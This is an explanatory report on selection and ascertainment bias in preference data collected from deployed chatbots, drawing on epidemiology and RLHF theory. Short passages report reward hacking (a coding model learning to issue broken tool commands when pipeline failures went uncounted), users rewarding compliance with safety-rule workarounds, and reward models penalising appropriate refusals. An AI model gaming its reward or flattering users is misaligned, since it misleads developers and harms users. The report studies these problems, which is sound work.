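# Selection and ascertainment bias in preference data from deployed AI models

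## What feedback do deployed models collect, and what is it meant to measure?

Preference data are records of how people judge the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A record may be a thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts, or a complaint typed into the next message. Developers train later versions of the model partly on these records. Most have come from people hired to judge answers, but ordinary users now supply some.

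Users judge only answers that the current model writes, and most of the time they give no judgment. Epidemiologists face a similar problem because their data cover only the patients who came to the clinic, agreed to take part and stayed in touch. They have spent decades working out when such data mislead and what to do about it. Whether their methods also work for chatbots depends on how users come to give feedback.

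### From a click to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. A model that has already learned from a large body of text first imitates examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt (the text a user sends), each answer gets a rating, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People cannot rate every answer produced during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate them.

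The usual recipe, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, is to take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. Write x for a prompt together with an answer, and r(x) for that number, the score. If the data are choices between two answers to the same prompt, x₁ and x₂, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

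P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if they picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they picked the other. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A choice between two answers therefore doesn't show whether either was good, and both may be wrong.

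For single ratings the reward model predicts the chance of satisfaction directly, as p(x) = σ(r(x)). Let Y be 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The logistic loss is

−Y log p(x) − (1 − Y) log(1 − p(x))

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal objective as the average of this loss over every prompt and answer in the logs. A developer can't compute that average because most values of Y are unknown, but can compute the average over the answers that somebody rated. Selection bias makes the two averages differ.

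Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, the "Love" reaction, to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled a million answers 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they did not, and trained a reward model on these labels with the logistic loss. In the next round of training, the language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the update used the one that scored best. The score combined the heart model, weighted 0.1 or 0.3, with reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. An answer that annoyed a user gets the same 0 label as one that delighted a user who never opens the reaction menu.

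*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods, KTO and BCO, that train the language model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, without a separate reward model. Both methods still depend on which users gave that feedback.

### Clicks, behaviour and complaints

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer. The comparison site Arena does the same and allows a tie. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-step scale, though reward-model training often reduces this to a win or loss.

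Behavioural feedback is anything a user does that suggests what they thought of an answer but isn't meant as a rating, such as copying the answer, asking for another attempt, or leaving. Cursor, which makes a code editor, relies heavily on this feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe shipping a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, each trained on users' reactions to the last. Among other signals, they track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

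Data on user behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat a copied answer as the result of two unobserved conditions, that the user liked the answer and was disposed to act. A copy is therefore good evidence of satisfaction, but the absence of one is weak evidence of anything, since people paste factual answers into documents and rarely paste a pleasant chat anywhere.

Textual feedback appears in the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort it into praise and four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake, points out a mistake and corrects it, or asks for something missing ("Could you label y-axis in this plot?"). Praise was rare in the conversations they annotated by hand. Developers can learn what went wrong from a written complaint, but not from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating.

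All of these signals are proxies. Han and colleagues say they do not try to optimise true satisfaction directly, and they chose the heart partly because it correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and the analysis controlled for only some of the other differences between users.

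In paid annotation, by contrast, the developer decides what gets rated. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the company and a data vendor agree on long written instructions, and judgements arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. Annotators must choose between the answers on the screen and cannot skip the rating. However, they apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and they have no personal stake in the answer. For example, someone paid to compare two cover letters is not applying for the job. Users do have a stake in the answers they rate, but the developer does not control which answers those are.

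Companies mostly keep secret how much user feedback goes into today's models. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and some companies may use their users' clicks only to compare models, not to train them. OpenAI has confirmed that it does both. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update, and it uses thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns when it tests new models on small groups of users.

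### One conversation on its way into the data

Suppose a tenant asks a deployed model whether her landlord may keep her deposit. Several things have to happen before her opinion of the answer can reach a reward model.

Feedback comes only from people who use the product, and that group changes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study using OpenAI's own data, found that about 80% of active users with classifiable first names had typically masculine ones in the first months. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Feedback also depends on which questions people bring to the chatbot rather than to a lawyer or a friend, and this changes quickly too. In the year to July 2025, writing tasks fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. The model then writes one of many possible answers, and the user's feedback can only be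 about that one.

A user may read a response and close the window without rating it, whether or not she was satisfied. Even if she does rate it, the conversation may be excluded from the data. Chatterji and colleagues' sample left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts. They drew the sample for research, but developers who train on logs face many of the same exclusions. These exclusions are unlikely to be neutral, since a person may delete a conversation because of its subject, such as a looming eviction.

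Finally, the system has to record the user's verdict correctly. The same study used an automated classifier to infer satisfaction from the user's next message, but a contented user may leave without sending one. Classifiers can also miss feedback that users do give. When Liu and colleagues had a language model look for feedback in fully annotated conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages that human readers had marked. Data pipelines can introduce errors too. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every case in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because those failures never counted against the model, it learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by recording the invalid commands as failures.

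Medical cohorts pass through a similar series of filters. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines the biases in using HealthNuts, a study of 5,279 infants in Melbourne, to estimate whether breastfeeding affects asthma. HealthNuts recruited infants at routine immunisation sessions if their parents could read English and consented. Many families had left the study by the time the child turned six, and for the rest, the study relied on parents' reports to identify asthma.

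### Why a verdict is missing

The notation for these steps comes mostly from *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). As above, x is a prompt with its answer, and Y is the verdict, which exists whether or not the user reveals it. The feedback indicator R is 1 if the user left feedback on the answer and 0 if not. An answer's feedback propensity is the probability that R = 1. F is the polarity, positive or negative, that the system recorded, and it exists only where R = 1. F can differ from Y, for instance when a user taps the wrong button or a classifier labels a sarcastic "great job" as positive. Averaging the ratings gives, at best, the average of Y among answers with R = 1, which may be quite different from the average of Y over all answers.

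How much rated answers differ from unrated ones depends on why feedback is missing. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 coding answers, of which 60% satisfy users, and 1,000 chatty ones, of which 90% do. Users rate 4% of the coding answers and 1% of the chatty ones, regardless of whether they were satisfied. That produces 40 coding ratings, 24 of them positive, and 10 chatty ratings, 9 of them positive. Overall, 66% of ratings are positive, when the true satisfaction rate is 75%. Because the topic of each answer is logged, an analyst can easily correct the error by averaging the positive rates for the two topics, weighted by traffic. Statisticians call such data missing at random, even though the missingness can follow a strong pattern. The term requires only that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The HealthNuts analysis relied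 on this assumption. Poorer families could drop out more often without biasing the results, provided that among families with the same recorded characteristics, a child's asthma made no difference to who stayed.

If 800 of 1,000 answers on a single topic satisfy users, and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave feedback, the log holds eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down. The product then seems to satisfy half its users when it satisfies four in five. These data are missing not at random, meaning that a user's verdict affects whether it is recorded, even after adjusting for the other recorded facts. The response ratio κ, the dissatisfied users' chance of leaving feedback divided by the satisfied users' chance, is 4 here. A product that satisfied half its users and received feedback from 1.6% of each group would produce the same log. The same problem would arise in HealthNuts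 if parents of wheezing children kept their appointments more often than otherwise similar parents. Morandi and Viswanathan consider a κ above 1 normal for chatbot feedback.

Selection bias, the wider term, is the error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those it is meant to represent. *Addressing Selection and Confounding Biases in Dental Claims Data* gives a medical example. Researchers who use insurance records to study gum treatment and diabetes see only people with both dental and medical cover. Because cover affects whether the records show a treatment or a diagnosis, the two can appear linked among insured people even if there is no biological link. A similar bias can arise when a chatbot's reward model learns only from logged-in users who allow training on their chats but shapes answers for everyone.

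An unrepresentative sample can still give accurate results. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, points out that the classic work on smoking and lung cancer studied British doctors, who were not a random sample of the population. If professionals opt out of training more often than students do, the logs will contain too many students. That distorts the average satisfaction rate only if students' satisfaction differs from other users', and it distorts a comparison of two styles of answer only if students rank the styles differently.

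Ascertainment bias arises when some outcomes are more likely than others to be detected. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* lists two causes, closer surveillance of some groups and uneven recording of outcomes. First10EM's *Ascertainment bias* gives the example of a rich district with easy access to mammography, which will report more breast cancer than a poor one even if the disease is equally common in both. With a chatbot, faulty code crashes within a minute and gets a thumbs-down, while an invented historical date may go unnoticed in a user's essay for years. In a cohort study, one can usually distinguish selection from ascertainment because enrolment comes before diagnosis. In user feedback, the two often occur together because a single click both adds the answer to the dataset and supplies its outcome.

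### Whose satisfaction?

Both definitions of selection bias and the arithmetic above assume a target population, the group that the data are meant to represent. Until someone specifies that population, a dataset is neither biased nor unbiased. Wijesuriya and colleagues begin by specifying theirs as all babies born in Melbourne who could be breastfed. Developers rarely specify a target population, and there are at least three candidates.

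All current users are the easiest population to target, since developers can see in the logs what they ask even when they rate nothing. But a model trained today will serve the users of next month or next year. Collecting every verdict from every ChatGPT user in early 2023 would have avoided selection bias for that population, but the data could still have been a poor guide to the users of 2025. One user's complaint also may not apply to future users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. They had a language model judge which complaints should apply to all future users asking the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of those judgements. Roughly half of the complaints are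 therefore doubtful evidence about what other users want, even though they are sound evidence about the person who complained.

Answers also affect people who never get to rate them, such as the tenant's landlord, a patient whose nurse looked up a dose, or the target of a scam letter. More feedback from users would not fill this gap, because it measures whether the user approved of an answer, not how it affected other people. Liu and colleagues found that users praised a model for going along with attempts to get around its safety rules, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model, which was based on heart reactions, gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. A developer who cares about third parties needs another way to measure what happened to them.

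Some of this is forecasting, such as who will sign up next year and what they will ask. But whether the landlord's interests count is a value judgment, and so is how to weight the users, though that seems like a technical choice. Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample by conversation, in which heavy users appear in proportion to their traffic, and another by user, with at most six messages from each. A reward model fitted to a sample drawn by conversation gives a person who starts fifty chats a day fifty times the influence of a person who starts one. A developer may have good reasons to want that weighting, but can't derive them from the logs.

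## How do a model's earlier answers shape the feedback it receives?

A deployed chatbot affects its own feedback data. Users can rate only the answers it gives, and those answers influence what they ask next, whether they come back and what they grow to like. Users' reasons for asking also affect both the answer they get and what they think of it. If a developer trains the next model on this feedback, any distortion in it can carry over into the next round of feedback.

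### Answers the model rarely gives

Suppose 10,000 tenants ask a chatbot how to recover a deposit. It drafts a polite letter 99.9% of the time and suggests a free mediation service the other 0.1%. If 1% of answers get feedback, the log will contain about 100 ratings of letters and probably none of the mediation advice, which came up only ten times. Mediation may well be the better advice, but the developers couldn't learn that from these ratings.

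Epidemiologists would call this a problem of positivity, the condition that every case in the target population had some chance of being observed. Positivity usually holds technically, because language models give almost any text some tiny probability. But a developer with a few thousand ratings is unlikely to see a response that had a one-in-a-million chance of being generated.

In the theory of data coverage, the coverage constant C measures how serious the gap is. It is the largest ratio, across all answers, between the probability that the new model gives an answer and the probability that the logging model gave it. If the new model suggests mediation with probability 0.5 and the logging model did so with probability 0.001, C is at least 500. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by at most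 a constant times C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned scores on logged answers. When C is large, scores that look accurate across the log can still be badly wrong on the answers that the new model prefers.

How much coverage a developer needs depends on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Write π₀(a) for the logging model's probability of giving answer a, and π(a) for the new model's. DPO fits

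P(a preferred to a′) = σ(β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(a′)/π₀(a′)])

where β sets how strongly training holds the new model near the old one. Suppose the logging model wrote a letter half the time, a phone script half the time and never suggested mediation, and users preferred the letter in two comparisons out of three. With β = 1, a new model that gives the three answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time fits these data perfectly. So does one that gives them 2%, 1% and 97% of the time. Song and colleagues prove a stricter version, in which DPO has learned nearly correct scores for both rated answers and the model can still drift towards the unrated one.

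Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is safer in this respect. The language model writes new answers during training, and a penalty for straying from the starting model applies to those answers too. If the scores are bounded, the model can't stray far, so the data need to cover only models close to the original. Song and colleagues added a similar penalty to DPO and tested it on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate of the larger of two models rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. The penalty keeps a model near answers that people have rated, but it can't show whether mediation was good advice.

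A reward model can sometimes predict the value of an unrated answer from its features. If tenants prefer a letter with one legal citation to a letter with none, a simple model will predict that two citations are better still. Such predictions are reliable only while the pattern holds, and it would not hold for a letter with twenty citations, which few tenants want.

### Why developers want fresh data

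Developers generally prefer comparisons between answers from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model they are training). Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Lambert explains that models differ in how they write, so preferences about a closely related model's answers are more reliable in training, but adds that the need for such "on-policy" data is not well documented.

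*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation by comparing a learner that draws all its comparisons from the original model with one that retrains after each batch and draws the next batch from the updated model. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the model closer to the target, so it produces more of the answers that the learner needs to compare. To reach an error of ε, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to C/ε² for the first learner in the worst case, and to C × ln(1/ε) for the second. When ε = 0.01, C is multiplied by 10,000 for the first learner and by about 5 for the second.

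The proof assumes that a judge with fixed preferences labels every pair. Chatbot users label few pairs, and their preferences may change. The result is a good reason to collect new comparisons, but it doesn't show that new clicks are unbiased. Developers can also try to correct older data by reweighting answers according to how likely each model was to generate them. Neither approach helps much with the mediation advice if successive models hardly ever give it.

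### Abandoned questions and departing users

Users learn what a chatbot does badly and stop asking it to do those things. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected chatbot transcripts along with users' own accounts, one frustrated participant "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well."

Suppose a chatbot satisfies 40% of people who want spreadsheet formulas and 90% of those who want proofreading. If the two tasks are equally common, satisfaction averages 65%. If disappointed users then stop asking for formulas, and formula requests fall to a tenth of the total, the average rises to 85% even though the model hasn't improved.

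*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how much prompts depend on the model. The researchers randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older or newer image generator and asked them to reproduce a target picture over at least ten attempts. The newer generator produced closer matches, but running the older generator's prompts on it achieved only 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people adapting their prompts. Prompts logged under an old model can therefore be a poor sample of what users will send to its successor. Because participants had a fixed task and a cash incentive, the experiment shows how people rephrase a request but not how often they give up on one.

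Some users leave the conversation after a refusal. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied refusals in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Models choose words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a borderline request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The study measured only whether users continued that conversation, so we can't infer how many stopped using the product.

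Mistakes alone may not drive people away. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students who ran into unintended or inconsistent answers were much slower to stop using ChatGPT, with a hazard ratio of 0.01 (below 1 means a lower risk of leaving). A ratio that extreme is suspect, because students who stay longer have more chances to see a strange answer. The paper also found that students tended to leave when the chatbot kept apologising without fixing the problem. This is plausible, and it suggests that the users who leave have the most serious complaints.

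Departures can also reduce a whole group's share of the feedback. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models users who are more likely to leave after worse results, so a poorly served group makes up less of the next training set. Suppose 10% of users write in Welsh, and each month 80% of them stay, compared with 95% of everyone else. With no new arrivals, Welsh speakers make up 1.4% of users after a year. Training the next model then puts even less weight on improving its Welsh. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) proves that such disparities can widen under fairly mild conditions, even when the developer imposes a fairness rule, if the rule ignores how users join and leave.

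Questions that users decide not to ask leave no record in the log, which makes them harder to correct for than unrated answers. An unrated answer still leaves a prompt that an analyst can compare with others.

### Prompts that users write themselves

Confounding arises when a third factor affects both an exposure and its outcome. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer because many of them smoke. In preference data, the exposure is the answer a user sees and the outcome is how the user judges it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that confounding can arise when users write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do.

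In their causal diagram, the user's background or purpose affects the prompt, which affects the two answers on offer. The prompt and answers help determine the reward that the user privately assigns to each answer, and the rewards determine the choice. The user's background also affects the rewards directly. Background therefore affects the choice by two routes, and a log containing only texts and choices isn't enough to separate them.

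Suppose 90% of the people who ask about a drug by its chemical name are doctors. Given a technical answer and a plain one, 90% of doctors and 20% of laypeople choose the technical answer. In the log, the technical answer wins 83% of the time. If the same question went to a group that was 10% doctors, the technical answer would win 27% of the time.

The 83% figure is correct for the people who currently ask that question, so a developer who wants to serve only them doesn't need to correct it. It becomes a problem if patients start asking the question too, or if the reward model generalizes the preference for technical answers to everyone's questions.

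Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out when a log can answer such "what if" questions. Write L(q; a, a′) for the choice a user would make if shown answers a and a′ to prompt q, whether or not this ever happens. Three assumptions together guarantee that the average of L over all users equals the average choice among those who actually saw that combination:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the user would make for the texts on the screen.
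- Unconfoundedness: the choices users would make are independent of which prompt and answers they get.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

The third assumption is practically impossible to meet with free text, because most possible texts never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two others. The first, latent sufficiency, is that texts affect rewards only through a limited set of features, such as topic, accuracy and tone. The second, latent positivity, is that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. If users' backgrounds confound the data, the analyst must know those backgrounds, and the assumptions must hold within each group. For example, doctors must sometimes see plain answers, and laypeople must sometimes see technical ones.

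Their first experiment tested what happens when two features of an answer usually rise and fall together. They took answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated artificial preferences that gave the two features weights of one quarter and three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the features. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar new pairs, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the features pulled in opposite directions. The correlation in the full dataset was 0.63, so the problem arises in ordinary data. How much each feature matters can be learned only from pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. In an idealised case with normally distributed features, such pairs make up half the data at zero correlation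 and about 14% at 0.9.

The second experiment tested confounding directly. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters had judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Other researchers had added artificial labels so that every pair of responses had both judgements. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a rater's purpose matched the type of prompt, from 100%, as in the original data, down to 50%, equivalent to assigning prompts at random. All their reward models received the rater's purpose as an input. A simple model treated it like any other input, while an "adversarial" model was also penalised for encoding the purpose in its internal representation of the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent on unseen pairs.

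| Purpose matches prompt type in training | Simple, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs | Simple, matched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 60.0 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 68.4 |

Guessing would score 50%. The adversarial method helps only while some mismatched examples remain. Accuracy on matched pairs rises as the confounding gets worse, so a developer who tests a reward model only on data collected in the usual way would see an improvement. Real conditions are harder, because developers rarely know a user's purpose.

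When prompts are assigned at random, doctors and laypeople judge the same mix of questions, so a person's background no longer influences which prompts they get or predicts which answers they see. Their tastes still differ, and an average over both groups may suit neither, but it is at least the average the developer meant to measure. However, people then judge answers to questions they never asked. Lambert describes the related open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery. Separating the two roles makes long conversations impractical to rate.

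Models already choose their words with some randomness, which Kireyev's comparison relied on. For a fixed prompt, a user's background can therefore affect which answer they get only through what the model has been told. This makes comparisons between answers to the same prompt sound for the people who send it, but they may not hold for people who don't.

### Tastes that change with exposure

A model's earlier answers can change what users sincerely prefer. For example, if a chatbot puts every answer in bullet points, some users may dislike this at first but get used to it, and a year later they may mark down a new model that writes in paragraphs.

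Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite studies in which AI assistance changed the tone and vocabulary of people's writing, made their creations more alike, and shifted their opinions when the assistant was biased. These changes in what people write and believe probably also affect how people rate chatbots, at least sometimes, but that is an inference. If ratings do shift, whether that counts as bias depends on whether the developer wants to satisfy users' original tastes or the ones they have acquired.

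### What the theorems say about repeated retraining

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed a loop like the one at the image service Midjourney, which offers several pictures and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In each round, the current model produces K outputs and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the output's reward. The next model trains only on the picked outputs.

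They prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward the first model could reach. The increase stops only when all outputs have the same reward. In the long run, the model produces nothing but the highest-reward outputs that the first model could already produce, and its variety disappears.

This can happen quickly. Suppose a model writes brisk and chatty answers equally often, and 73% of users who see one of each pick the brisk one. Training on those picks makes 62% of the next model's answers brisk, rising to 93% after five rounds and 99.7% after ten. More than a quarter of users still prefer chatty answers when they see both, but they now hardly ever see one. At Cursor's fastest pace, ten rounds would take about two days.

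Ferbach and colleagues also show that, when K is very large, t rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback with the penalty weight β set to 1/t. Each round thus loosens the tie to the original model without anyone choosing to loosen it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for users who keep some outputs and discard others, and warns that developers may struggle to control the implicit reward. However, the same paper found that the loop made models considerably better at planning, where curation can select correct plans.

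Mixing in data from outside the loop limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the outside data if users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options users choose from (under half for two options, under a quarter for four). Rewards still rise above their starting level. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a relatively small amount of real data is enough to stabilise training, but in its language-model setting the rest of the data is earlier models' output rather than users' picks.

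These results assume that users' tastes stay fixed. Wei and colleagues instead assume that tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. With no outside data, any output can become permanently dominant if the model already produces it often enough and users' tastes are already close to it. The starting point determines which output dominates, and that output may not be the one users originally liked best. With enough outside data, the feedback loop settles in the same place wherever it starts.

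In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result about beliefs. They consider a language model that learns from its users, who then treat its answers as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. The group's beliefs fail to converge on the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the model's trust in them and their trust in the model, exceeds 1.

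### Simulations and evidence from real users

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator trained on small photographs in ten categories, using a formula to simulate human choices. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and the researchers used the formula to select 2,500. When the formula rewarded resemblance to an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes over ten rounds. A second formula rewarded images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever their category. The categories' shares of the output still became steadily more unequal, because some categories are easier to recognise than others. Mixing in real photographs kept the shares roughly balanced. Users who reward answers that are easy to judge could similarly make a chatbot's coverage of topics more uneven, even if they don't favour any topic.

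Qiu and colleagues also simulated people with 100 copies of a small language model. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them, and their opinions converged on extreme positions for all four topics tested. This shows that the feedback loop can produce convergence, but not how strongly it affects human users, because language models playing people may be easier to persuade than people are.

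Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, which has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 people who used ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and checked whether its trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a new model version. On their main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. A change in who was using the site could also explain this, so they also followed the most active 1% of users over time. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards for this group, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

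The longer trends were mixed, with diversity falling among GPT-4 users and rising among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, and the study measured what people wrote about, not how they rated answers. The results are early evidence that model updates change what users say, but they don't show that training on users' feedback caused the change. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies with their own chatbots could test this with randomised experiments.

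## Who gives feedback, and which answers draw it?

Training on user feedback pulls a model towards the tastes of the people who give it. Most users rarely give feedback, and those who do aren't a random sample. Researchers have measured some differences between raters and other users, but several common beliefs about raters are still guesses.

### How often people respond

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 regular users of a coding assistant for Google's own engineers over nine weeks. The users had about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages. They clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 answers, or 0.6%, and these clicks came from 2% of conversations. By contrast, a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the users' messages, and seven in eight of those were negative.

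Behavioural signals are more plentiful still. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes Asta, a service with one tool that finds papers and another that writes reports. Users rated fewer than 2% of reports but clicked links in at least 15%. But clicks depend on the task and on the user's experience with the tool. In the paper finder, the odds of a click were about half as high for requests to generate text as for other requests. Between a user's first and fourth query, clicks on papers fell by 24%, apparently because users had learned to get what they needed from the results list. In the report writer, clicks on cited evidence rose by 27% over the same span. A developer who treated clicks as a measure of satisfaction would conclude that, with experience, users come to like the paper finder less and the report writer more.

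New users can also leave before they give much feedback. Only 10% of first-time Asta users who hit an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first query worked.

### Frequent users and everyone else

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They sought people who had given feedback, so the 76% who had clicked thumbs up or down can't be used to estimate ordinary rates, but comparisons within the sample are more useful. Daily users were more likely to have clicked a thumb, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (0.17 and 0.15, where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one). Most demographic differences were small, although written comments varied by region. Of the 78 people who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third hadn't known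 they could.

People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development or to say something about their own use of the product. Social and ethical concerns were the least common motive listed. Users' reports of how often they give feedback look doubtful. More than half of those who had clicked a thumb said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with ratings in 2% of conversations at Google.

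Raters can differ sharply from other users without being any more or less satisfied. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, provides a small test. Of the people who finished the questionnaire, 81% used chatbots daily, compared with 29% of those who gave up partway. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 20 of the people who gave up had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap.

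### Do people rate only the best and worst answers?

Discussions of user feedback often assume that people rate the answers that delight or infuriate them and ignore the rest, but no published study seems to have measured this for chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, says only that users may be more likely to rate notably good or bad answers. To test the assumption, a developer would have to ask a random sample of users how satisfied they were with an answer, then check which of them had rated it unprompted.

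In Google's logs, 32 of the roughly 200 answers that engineers rated (16%) also drew a clearly positive or negative message. That is twice the rate for messages in general, so people may be more likely to rate answers that provoked a reaction. But the same pattern would appear if some people both rate more often and write with more feeling, whatever the answer. Most of the rated answers drew no detectable emotion.

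Whether feedback leans positive or negative depends heavily on how users give it. About three quarters of Claude's thumbs ratings in late 2024 were positive, whereas typed feedback is mostly complaints. One likely reason is that a complaint, unlike a thank-you, can get the user a better answer.

Most ratings can be positive even when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. If 92% of users were satisfied and the dissatisfied were four times as likely to rate, about 74% of ratings would still be positive. The Claude figures are therefore compatible with both Morandi and Viswanathan's view that dissatisfied users respond more and the opposite view.

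Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs or to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to Claude. When users rated these conversations, they gave a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for rated conversations. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. This trend may reflect a change in how users treat Claude or a change in who gave feedback.

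### Consent and opt-outs

Developers can't train on every conversation they log. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from free and individual paid ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. By default, it did not train on data from business, education or API customers. Anthropic adopted similar rules that autumn. It asked individual Claude users to choose, with permission switched on by default, and exempted workplace, government, education and API customers. Google made a similar distinction between personal Gemini accounts and Workspace business accounts. Companies sometimes revise these terms, which can change whose conversations enter the data.

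A tenant who asks about her deposit on a free account can have her conversation used as training data, but a conversation in which her landlord's solicitor asks the same question through the firm's account normally can't be used. Professional work done on personal accounts still enters the data, but it may not resemble work done on an employer's system.

OpenAI's terms allowed OpenAI to train on a whole conversation if a user who had opted out of training clicked thumbs up or down. For these users, giving feedback meant consenting to training, so a developer would see only the conversations that they felt strongly enough, or were careless enough, to rate.

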